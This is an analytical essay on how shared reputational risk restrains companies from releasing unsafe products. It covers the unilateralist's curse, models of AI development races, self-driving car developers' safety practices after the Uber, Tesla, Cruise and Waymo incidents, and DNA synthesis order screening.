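*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each will act only if the action seems beneficial. A harmful action will still happen if even one of them misjudges it. The chance of such a mistake rises with the number of people who can act independently, an effect the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

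If each of *n* actors has a chance *q* of misjudging a harmful act as safe, the chance that all of them judge it correctly is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

When *q* is 5%, this is 23% for five actors and 64% for 20.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *q* from the size of people's errors. Each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, equally likely to be too high or too low. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial. With four people, there is about an even chance that somebody acts. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, but the most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the more estimates there are, the further the most favourable one tends to be from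 the truth.

Their clearest historical example is the spread of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced them, but almost none lived in the wild. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the heater industry, the curse would remain a problem even if every company cared as much about its rivals and the public as about itself. Trout makes this point about AI with an imaginary founder who doesn't mind losing money, sincerely believes he has made superhuman AI safe, and releases it despite warnings. Among companies that do pursue profit, each newcomer adds another chance that one of them will make a mistaken estimate or have very little exposure. More competitors may also weaken the fear itself.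 Trout cites economic models in which companies take less care to protect their reputations as competition increases.

The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent. But companies in one industry hire from the same universities, read the same research and may run the same safety tests, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If 20 companies all relied on a single test with a 5% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a mistaken release would be 5%, compared with 64% if their errors were independent. But if the test did miss the danger, all 20 companies would think the product safe, so the mistaken release would be more widespread.

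The formula also assumes that nobody learns from the others' restraint. If 19 competent companies have studied the same product and left it alone, the twentieth should suspect that its own favourable assessment is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much this should raise a careful actor's threshold for acting. In one version of their model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but with two people each should require 0.54, and with four each should require 1. They can apply these thresholds without talking to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could act.

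A business has less reason to be so modest about its own judgment. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bidders learn to bid less because they pay for their own mistakes. A heater company that wrongly thinks its product is safe pays for only part of the damage, and it may want the market to itself.

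The same reasoning can count against restraint. If a beneficial act requires everyone's agreement, one person who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it. With 20 people and a 5% chance of error each, there is again a 64% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Requiring unanimous consent to break a safety norm would shift the final say from the most optimistic company, which has it when the norm lasts only until the first breach, to the most pessimistic.

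Whether it is worse to release a harmful product or to hold back a good one depends on the product. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone. The objection is weaker where a mistaken release could do irreversible harm, because a good product that companies wrongly hold back can still go on sale later.

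### When competition leads to early release

Even identical companies with identical beliefs can rush a product out. Askell and colleagues analyse this with a game between two companies that can each develop AI responsibly or cut corners. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The heater example shows how this works. Consider the company with an exposure of 300 and a single rival. If both hold back, it neither gains nor loses. If it holds back and the rival sells, it loses 8. If it sells, it gains 10 and expects to lose 15, so it ends up 5 worse off whatever the rival does. It would therefore rather hold back if the rival will, and rather sell if the rival will. Let *t* be the chance it gives the rival of holding back. Holding back is better if

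−8(1 − *t*) > −5,

which means that *t* must be above 37.5%. With less trust than that, the company sells a product that it would have preferred neither company to sell. Trust doesn't matter for every company. The start-up, with its exposure of 100, would sell whatever it expected its rival to do, and a company with an exposure of 400 would hold back even if it were certain that its one rival would sell.

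Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make a company more likely to hold back: it trusts its rivals, it gains more when everyone is careful, it loses less when it alone is careful, it gains less by cheating on careful rivals, and everyone loses more when nobody is careful. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, gives damage to public trust in the whole industry as an example of such a shared loss.

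A rival's accidents hurt a company whether or not it cuts corners too, so fear of a shared loss restrains the company only if its own carelessness makes that loss more likely.

Askell and colleagues also ask why companies in other industries where speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, don't all race to release unsafe products. They think the most likely explanation is that law, liability and customers penalize carelessness there. They doubt that being first is always an advantage, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn more about what customers and regulators want. If that advantage is small, *g* is small too, and firms are less likely to break the norm. They expect the pressure to be greatest when companies are close together in a race, since saving a little time can then decide which one leads.

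Choi and colleagues work out more precisely when a race leads to early release. In their model, two companies can each release an AI system now, or test it first and perhaps release it later. Early release reveals whether the system is safe, but if it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and the company pays part of the cost. A company that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

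Suppose a system has a 52% chance of being unsafe, and a catastrophe would cost the company as much as one period of success would earn. On average, early release loses 4% of a period's profit, and if testing is perfect, the two companies would earn more in total by waiting. But if the first company to release keeps 60% of the market, it gains an extra tenth of the market by being first, provided that both systems turn out to be safe.

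If the two systems are always both safe or both unsafe, there is a 48% chance that both are safe. Being first is then worth 4.8% of a period's profit on average, which is more than the 4% loss, so both companies release early. If the two risks are unrelated, there is only a 23% chance that both systems are safe, and being first is worth 2.3%, which is too little to justify releasing alone. But if both companies release early, they share the customers and each bears only half of the 4% loss, so each will release if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both companies would prefer to wait, and would if each were confident that the other would too.

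Similar technology makes a race more likely in this model because each company is more likely to face a successful rival. But if testing is unreliable and the two systems are very similar, each company may wait for the other to release first, because it can learn a lot from watching. Both can then release later than would maximize their combined profits. In the main version of the model, once the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73%, neither company releases early whether or not they compete. Competition does the most harm when the risk is below that level but still high enough to make a release a bad bet.

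The model leaves out much of what makes a reputational norm distinctive. The two companies are identical, so neither has less to lose, although Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real AI companies differ in how they approach safety. The companies also don't share a reputation. If one company's system fails and the other's is safe, the safe company takes the whole market, whereas in a reputation commons it would lose customers too. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system without causing further harm. The results explain how a race could start, but they don't measure how often AI companies release too early.

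### Retaliation and foresight

In the heater example, each company chooses as though its decision won't affect the others' decisions. A cleverer start-up would realize that three companies are likely to follow it, each with a 5% chance of a fire. It would be partly responsible for those fires, and they would hurt it too. Its net gain from selling is 5, so it would hold back if it stood to lose more than about 33 from a fire at one of the other three, which is a third of its loss from a fire of its own.

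Barnett and King's research on chemical accidents gives a rough idea of whether this is realistic. Before the Bhopal disaster, other companies lost about a fifth as much after an accident as the responsible company did. In the five years after Bhopal, they lost about four-fifths as much. If heater companies were similar, knowing that the others would follow would stop the start-up from selling only once the public was already suspicious of the whole industry. In calmer times, it would sell anyway.

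The start-up might also worry about later years. Askell and colleagues point out that companies usually face each other many times, so they can build trust and retaliate against anyone who breaks it. Suppose the start-up gains 5 in its first year of selling, but its rivals then launch their own overnight heaters so aggressively that it is 3 worse off in every later year than if it had never sold any. It should then hold back if it values next year's money at more than 62.5% of this year's. Most companies do, but a company that gives itself only an even chance of surviving the year does not. Retaliation therefore has the least effect on companies that fear of commercial failure has already made most willing to take risks.

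Punishment is also a problem, because the obvious way for a heater company to retaliate is to sell the dangerous product itself, which exposes it to the loss it was trying to avoid. The largest company would expect to lose 50 to save 42, so its threat to retaliate isn't believable. The companies with the strongest reasons to defend the norm are the least able to do so by breaking it, so they would need another way to punish a rival, such as refusing to work with it.

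Companies also need to know that someone has broken the norm before they can retaliate. A heater is either on sale or it isn't, but safety testing comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues note that a company may underinvest in safety without realizing it, and that rivals may disagree about whether it has kept to an agreement. OpenAI's summary warns of "negative spirals", in which one company stops cooperating because it has lost trust, and others then stop too. A misunderstanding could start one. Askell and colleagues suggest that some willingness to forgive can prevent this, although a company that forgives too readily encourages its rivals to see how much they can get away with.

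Very rapid progress would weaken all of these restraints. Askell and colleagues think it could make AI development more like a game with a single round, in which companies have less reason to cooperate. Rivals can't usefully punish a breach a year later if the breach has already decided who leads the market.

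## What happened when self-driving car developers took different risks?

Companies testing self-driving cars on public roads have faced a choice much like the heater makers'. Any of them could save money or learn faster by dropping a precaution, and US federal law did little to stop them. Most took similar precautions anyway. Uber and Tesla each took risks that others avoided, and a collision involving a third company, Cruise, later tested whether regulators would blame its rivals too.

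### The precautions developers shared

The most visible precaution was the safety driver, a trained employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. In 2018 almost every company testing the technology used one, according to Quartz's *Despite Uber's fatality, most carmakers are carrying on with self-driving tests*. Developers also tended to begin on easy routes and add harder ones gradually. SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards for the car industry, had recommended both practices in 2015, but no company had to follow its guidelines.

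In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments covering 12 subjects, such as how a car detects objects and what it does if its software fails. NHTSA hoped the self-assessments would build public trust and encourage the industry to set its own norms, but it neither approved nor graded them. Few developers took part. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents for the federal government, counted 16 self-assessments in a year when 62 developers held permits to test in California (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The 16 also varied a lot in detail. The self-assessments were hardly a norm, since most developers ignored them, so the use of safety drivers is a better test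 of whether developers acted on a shared fear of reputational damage.

Even the safety driver was partly a legal requirement. California gave testing permits only to companies that trained their operators and had first tested their cars in controlled conditions. Arizona required almost nothing as long as someone was in the car. A developer that used trained drivers in Arizona did more than the law required, but not necessarily to protect its reputation. It may have wanted to avoid lawsuits, or needed someone competent to correct its unfinished software.

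Pennsylvania provides better evidence that reputation mattered. In 2018 it introduced voluntary testing permits. All six developers testing there applied, and officials told the NTSB that the permit was attractive because it served as the state's stamp of approval. Every developer in the state also put two operators in each car, although the guidance allowed one at speeds of up to 25 mph, or one with extra training at higher speeds. By then, however, a crash in Arizona had shown the whole industry the risk of using only one operator.

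### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber originally put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simpler and that using one person per car let it run more test cars. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars interfered with each other.

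On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

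The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, but none worked solely on assessing the risks of road tests. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. The NTSB also criticized Arizona, which had let Uber test without submitting any safety plan.

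It is debatable whether Uber had breached a norm, since every car still carried a trained driver. But it was clearly taking more risk than before, and having little to lose doesn't explain why, because Uber was a famous company with a large existing business to protect. It seems more likely that Uber underestimated the danger, which was easy to do because it had assigned nobody to estimate it. There were warnings. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' cars for over a year.

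### What rivals did after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's right to test a week later. Toyota paused its tests too, saying the crash might affect its test drivers emotionally. The chipmaker Nvidia, which supplied Uber, also suspended its road tests, and a Hyundai executive promised more caution, according to The Drive's *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*. Boston's transportation department halted tests by two start-ups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, while it reviewed their safety procedures.

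These pauses are weak evidence of reputational fear. Toyota gave a reason that concerned its staff, although a company worried about its image might well prefer to give such a reason. Nvidia said it wanted to learn from the crash. Silicon Republic reported that Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% on 27 March, wiping out more than $11 billion in market value, but technology shares in general fell that day. Several large companies carried on. AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018) reported that Ford continued testing, General Motors kept to its plan to launch a car without a steering wheel in 2019, and BMW said the crash would not affect its project.

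Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was plainly trying to persuade people to judge it separately from Uber. Six days after Herzberg's death, its chief executive, John Krafcik, told an audience of car dealers that Waymo's software would probably have avoided the collision, though he couldn't prove it. The Los Angeles Times (2018) noted that Waymo was already carrying passengers in Arizona with nobody behind the wheel.

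Surveys suggest that the public became more wary of the whole technology. AAA, an American motoring organization, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that the share who said yes had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans* reported that it rose to 73% in April 2018, three weeks after the crash. A year later it was still 71%.

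With about 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of four points, a rise of ten points is probably real. But Uber may not have caused all of it, because Fox Business' *Drivers quickly losing trust in self-driving cars after incidents* mentions Tesla incidents in the same period. The crash also reversed a recent improvement in trust, since more people had been afraid in early 2017. AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so its figures don't show whether people who distrusted Uber would still have ridden with Waymo.

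The crash seems to have strengthened the industry's precautions. Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards* says many companies adopted stricter rules afterwards, such as monitoring their safety drivers and relying more on simulations and closed tracks. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph speed limit. It had also submitted a safety self-assessment to NHTSA, which it expanded in 2020. Later that year it agreed to sell its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora.

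Uber's staffing cut ended in a visible disaster within about five months, so rivals had no chance to see it succeed. Tesla's approach ran for much longer, which gave them that chance.

### Tesla hands the testing to its customers

On 20 October 2020, Tesla released a test version of software it called "Full Self-Driving" to a small group of customers. The software could steer through city streets and make turns, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Tesla warned in its release notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Insurance Journal's *Safety Regulator Vows to 'Closely Monitor' New Tesla Self-Driving Software* (2020) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calling these first customers "expert, careful" drivers. But they were not trained safety drivers, and Axios reported that in some videos they posted, their hands weren't always on the wheel.

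Musk argued that Tesla's own staff couldn't find every fault. Stanford CIS (2021), an internet law centre, quotes him as saying that it was impossible to test "all hardware configs in all conditions" internally, "hence public beta". He also expected the system to improve as it collected more data. Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, had earlier estimated that regulators worldwide would want about 6 billion miles of evidence before approving true self-driving. Tesla's customers were then driving about 3 million miles a day and would have taken five and a half years to reach that total at the same rate. Uber's 40 test cars in Tempe, each driving 200 miles a day, would have taken about 2,000 years.

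In his 2016 essay, Musk also defended the release of Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assistance system, writing that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or legal liability. He argued that Autopilot, when drivers used it correctly, was already much safer than a person driving alone. If that was true, companies that held back to protect their reputations were allowing deaths they could have prevented.

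Musk's evidence was weak. He pointed out that the United States had one road death for every 89 million miles driven, and that Autopilot would soon have covered more than twice that distance. Over that distance, a system exactly as dangerous as the average car would be expected to have about two deaths, but it would have about a 40% chance of one or none, so even a good record would have proved little. Drivers also used Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

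The NTSB's report on Uber gives another reason not to use customers as testers. People are very bad at watching an automated system for rare failures, and they get worse as the system improves, because they stop expecting it to fail. Uber's operator had completed three weeks of training and still looked away. The NTSB had already found that ordinary drivers' overreliance on driver-assistance systems contributed to two earlier crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Other people on the road also bear some of the risk. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Consumer Reports that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers had not agreed to take part in Tesla's tests.

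Fortune (2021) explained that Tesla's drivers remained liable for crashes because the software was officially only an assistance tool. A company that employs a safety driver is much more likely to have to pay for that driver's mistakes. Tesla therefore risked less, even though the same article called it the world's most valuable carmaker. It also had more to gain, since it had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road and sold the feature for $8,000, and Musk believed that delay would lead to deaths. These were reasons for Tesla to go ahead even if it valued its reputation as much as Waymo valued its own.

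### A protest and a new vocabulary

Two days after the release, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), an industry coalition whose members included Ford, General Motors and Waymo, called the use of untrained customers "dangerous and inconsistent with existing guidance and industry norms". It cited SAE's guidelines and NHTSA's encouragement of industry norms. PAVE later told Consumer Reports that untrained safety drivers could jeopardize public acceptance of automated vehicles. This warning is the clearest statement of a shared reputational fear in the episode, although companies paying for trained drivers also had a commercial interest in making Tesla do the same.

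PAVE had no power to punish Tesla. NHTSA said it would watch closely and act against unreasonable risks, but it didn't stop the release. Tesla's rivals also said little about the dispute in public. When Consumer Reports interviewed Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo in 2021, all three described their own precautions and declined to discuss Tesla's.

Self-driving car developers tried to avoid sharing a name with driver assistance systems. In January 2021, Waymo announced in *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* that it would stop using the term "self-driving". It complained that some carmakers used the term for systems that needed human supervision, and that people who misunderstood might take their hands off the wheel. A year later, the industry's trade association dropped "self-driving" from its name and became the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. Future Transport-News'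 *Leading Trade Association for Autonomous Vehicles Unveils New Brand* says the association wanted people to distinguish autonomous vehicles from driver assistance in order to "boost consumer trust and understanding".

The safety argument for this change was reasonable, and the change also protected Waymo's reputation. It exposed Waymo to much less harm than retaliating by taking the same risks as Tesla would have. But the new wording works only if the public learns the difference. The NTSB had observed in 2019 that people commonly used "self-driving" for cars that no manufacturer could honestly describe that way. No before-and-after survey has measured whether Waymo's choice of words helped.

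### Did anyone follow Tesla?

There is no clear case of another developer following Tesla in replacing trained drivers with customers, as would have happened if Tesla's breach had set off a chain like the one in the heater example. Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told Consumer Reports the following summer that they still used trained drivers, private tracks or both. They were describing their own conduct to a consumer magazine and may have overstated their caution, but anyone could have seen it if ordinary customers had been testing their cars.

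Waymo and Cruise removed safety drivers from some cars, which Hackaday (2020) reported in the same headline as the start of Tesla's test. But Waymo had begun carrying passengers without safety drivers in 2017, so it cannot have been copying Tesla's 2020 release. Removing the driver was also the intended last step of the gradual testing that developers had agreed on. A company may have taken that step too early, but that is different from asking an untrained customer to supervise unfinished software.

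Fear for the industry's reputation is only one reason Tesla's breach didn't spread. Waymo and Cruise were building taxi services, while Tesla sold cars, so Tesla's release took little business from them, and *b* in the previous section's model was close to zero. California law was another reason. It required a permit and trained operators for testing software meant to drive without supervision, but those rules didn't cover Tesla's software as long as Tesla described it as driver assistance.

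Ordinary carmakers are a better test because they competed with Tesla for buyers and could have released similar software under the same rules. General Motors' driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, at the time worked only on highways the company had mapped, and it used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. This suggests losing some business to Tesla was not enough to make General Motors drop its safeguards, though fear of lawsuits could explain its caution just as well.

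### Cruise loses its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, causing serious injuries.

Cruise made matters worse in how it described the collision to regulators. Its staff tried to show them a video that included the dragging, but technical problems stopped some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud. The company later published its own account of these meetings. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reported that Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere, saying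 it wanted to "earn public trust".

A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the company's employees had not meant to deceive anyone, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Fortune (2024) added that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating. As at Volkswagen, the appearance of concealment probably harmed the company more than the original failure did, since a human driver had caused the first impact.

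Cruise's robotaxi business never recovered. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding it, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The collision clearly contributed, but Cruise was losing money and had fallen behind Waymo, so the business might have closed anyway.

Waymo was the competitor with the most to fear from Cruise's failure. The two companies ran similar driverless taxis on the same streets, so Waymo could not distance itself from Cruise by describing its service differently. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) responded to the suspension by repeating the city's call for state regulators to reverse the unlimited expansion of autonomous vehicles. That reversal would have restricted Waymo as well, but the DMV had suspended only Cruise.

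On balance, Waymo probably gained from Cruise's collapse. It kept its permits and no longer faced its main competitor in San Francisco, as one would expect when regulators punish the responsible company and customers can tell the companies apart. By November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities. This growth doesn't prove that Cruise's collapse helped, because Waymo also had Alphabet's money and a head start in the technology. Still, any harm to Waymo's reputation was too small or too brief to stop it expanding.

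### What companies now have to report

Cruise's silence points to a weakness in any norm that depends on reputation. Only failures that outsiders hear about can damage a company's reputation, so it has a motive to disclose as little as possible. In 2019 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make the voluntary self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. In June 2021 NHTSA took a narrower step and ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance software.

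The order supplied some of the safety information that had previously come from reporters, crash victims and customers' videos. It applied to cars driven by Tesla's customers as well as to Waymo's taxis, however each company described its technology. In the media model discussed earlier, the order should make public information about a developer's safety more accurate, and so make carelessness less profitable. A company that hides a crash now also risks a legal penalty, even if the public would not have cared about the crash.

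The reports show what went wrong but not how a company plans to prevent crashes, which the self-assessments were meant to explain. A raw count of crashes is also of little use without knowing how far the cars drove. Tesla has asked NHTSA to treat its written descriptions of crashes as confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge who was at fault. In 2025 the agency amended the order so that companies no longer have to report some less serious crashes.

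Reporting requirements can even encourage risky choices. California makes developers report how often their software hands control back to the operator or the operator takes over, so a cautious company whose software hands over early would look worse. The NTSB cites critics who warn that a developer could improve its figures by programming the software to hand over less readily, which would keep it driving in situations it can't handle.

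### Waymo's turn

In June 2025 Tesla started its own taxi service in Austin, Texas. At first it put an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to watch the software. Five years earlier, PAVE had accused Tesla of neglecting a similar precaution. Tesla adopted this one for a service in which it could no longer treat the customer as the driver. This is only one decision, but it suggests that Tesla cared more about who had to answer for a crash than about what its competitors thought of it.

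On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had tried to correct the problem. Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had involved no injuries or collisions. Crash counts would therefore leave these incidents out, but a regulator has good reason to act on near misses before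 someone dies.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, which the California order didn't require. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had now halted freeway rides in California twice that year. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance, though it may also have feared similar orders elsewhere. A software fault found in one state could also cause a crash in another, so Waymo was protecting its own record whatever its reason for stopping.

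### Erosion or separation?

Self-driving cars are mainly a case of companies separating their reputations. Tesla repeatedly broke the norm of using trained drivers, which its competitors had publicly defended, but no robotaxi developer is known to have abandoned the norm in response. Those companies did become less affected by each other's failures. In 2018, a death involving one company's car led others to stop testing. In 2023, California removed Cruise's driverless cars from the road but let Waymo's keep running.

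This gave Waymo a stronger reason to make its own cars safe, since it could expect to keep the benefit of a good record. But it had less reason to worry about the safety of Tesla's cars. Waymo could protect itself by changing its wording, without persuading Tesla to change its software, and a change in Waymo's wording didn't make pedestrians near a Tesla any safer.

Distinguishing one company from the others also depended heavily on the law. California issued permits to each company individually, so it could suspend just one. It could also see more of what each company was doing than a customer could. In a state with no permits and few inspectors, officials who lost confidence in one developer might have had little choice but to tolerate or ban all of them.

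## How have biotechnology's voluntary limits held up?

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Researchers generally complied. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments they judged riskier.

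In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, backed those precautions with guidelines that called for committees at research institutions to oversee the work, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An institution that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. Most American researchers in the field depended on that one funder, so the threat worked on careful and careless laboratories alike. It didn't apply to companies that took no federal money, and new American rules on synthetic DNA have the same gap.

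### How DNA companies screen orders

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA chemically and mails it. Almost all orders are harmless, but the same service could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York made infectious poliovirus without a live sample, and one of them said they had meant it as a warning.

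Companies try to prevent misuse by screening both the order and the buyer. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous organisms. Many matches are false alarms, so under the stricter systems a biologist reviews each one. The company also confirms the customer's identity, checks the name against government lists, and asks anyone ordering the most sensitive sequences how they will use them.

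The biologist's time is a large part of the cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company fills 100,000 orders a year at $100 each, the software flags 1% of them, and a biologist paid $60 an hour spends an hour on each flagged order. The reviews cost $60,000 a year, or 0.6% of revenue. If competition cuts the price to $20 an order, the same reviews cost 3% of revenue. Epstein and colleagues report that by 2009 DNA prices were falling so far that revenues left little margin for this work.

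A company that fears causing an attack might still not pay for the reviews. If the company is worth $100 million and the reviews would remove the danger completely, spending $60,000 a year on them makes financial sense only if the yearly chance of a ruinous attack is above about one in 1,700. A company that put the chance at one in 100,000 would save money by skipping them, even though an epidemic could cost the public far more than the company is worth.

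### Why they started

Some companies screened anyway, for several reasons. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try screening software that another firm had developed.

The law gave DNA companies another reason. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to make the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered a harmless relative used as a vaccine. Epstein and colleagues say the companies worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious felony.

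In June 2006, a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a small piece of smallpox DNA from a supplier and wrote about how easy it had been. The fragment was harmless, but the story led to calls for tighter regulation. Epstein and colleagues think companies probably took it as a warning that the entire industry would face public relations problems if somebody used purchased DNA to cause harm. They made this inference 20 years later, but what they describe closely fits a reputation commons.

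A story like the *Guardian*'s is also much more likely than an attack. If the company in the example expected a 10% chance each year of losing $1 million in orders to an exposé, its expected annual loss would be $100,000, which is more than the reviews cost. Fear of bad publicity can therefore keep companies screening when fear of a catastrophe can't, as long as reporters or researchers keep testing them and publishing the results.

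That summer, seven companies including Blue Heron formed an association to harmonize their security practices, lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened, and avoid more laws like the one on smallpox. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the members worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007. But the association relied on volunteers and gradually stopped functioning.

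*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) attributes the early adoption of screening to security concerns as well as reputational and regulatory considerations. The history supports that mix of motives, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

### A cheaper standard appears and disappears

In 2007 five German companies formed the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which spent the next two years writing a code of conduct. The code required a human expert to examine every worrying match. In July 2009 the IASB announced that it would publish the final version in November.

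Two of the world's largest DNA manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, then proposed a different standard. Software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update, and no biologist would be involved. This was faster and cheaper but less thorough. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war".

In the heater example, the company with the least to lose was the first to break the norm, but here two of the biggest companies proposed weakening it. Big companies have a financial reason to do this, because automating saves more money as the number of orders grows.

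Critics objected that the new standard was weaker than many firms' existing practice, and by September GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn it. Under the heater model, smaller companies would have followed the two firms instead, since they risked losing orders to faster and cheaper rivals. On 3 November the IASB finished its code at a meeting that GeneArt attended but DNA2.0 did not. Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported that the code still required an expert to assess matches, and that it was unclear how many companies would sign up.

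Sixteen days later, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). According to their launch statement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Their common protocol was very similar to the IASB's code. It included human review of worrying matches, customer checks, and a requirement to keep written records for eight years.

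The two companies had only proposed their standard, so they could drop it easily, and they had proposed it publicly, so everyone could compare it with the stricter one. A company that had quietly stopped paying biologists might have met no criticism. Regulation was also close. A US government working group had been preparing guidance since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch. Companies that hoped to shape the guidance had good reason to look responsible that autumn, regardless of how they thought customers would react.

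The final guidance, issued in October 2010, was voluntary even for researchers with federal grants. Some people in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than companies had already adopted. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, reported that companies were widely following the guidance. The leading suppliers thus kept up a costly precaution for years, although no general law required it.

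### The suppliers outside the consortium

Most of the world's suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have never promised to screen orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 known providers. That count exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the biggest companies fill a large share of orders and some others may screen without advertising it. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium still represent most of the world's capacity.

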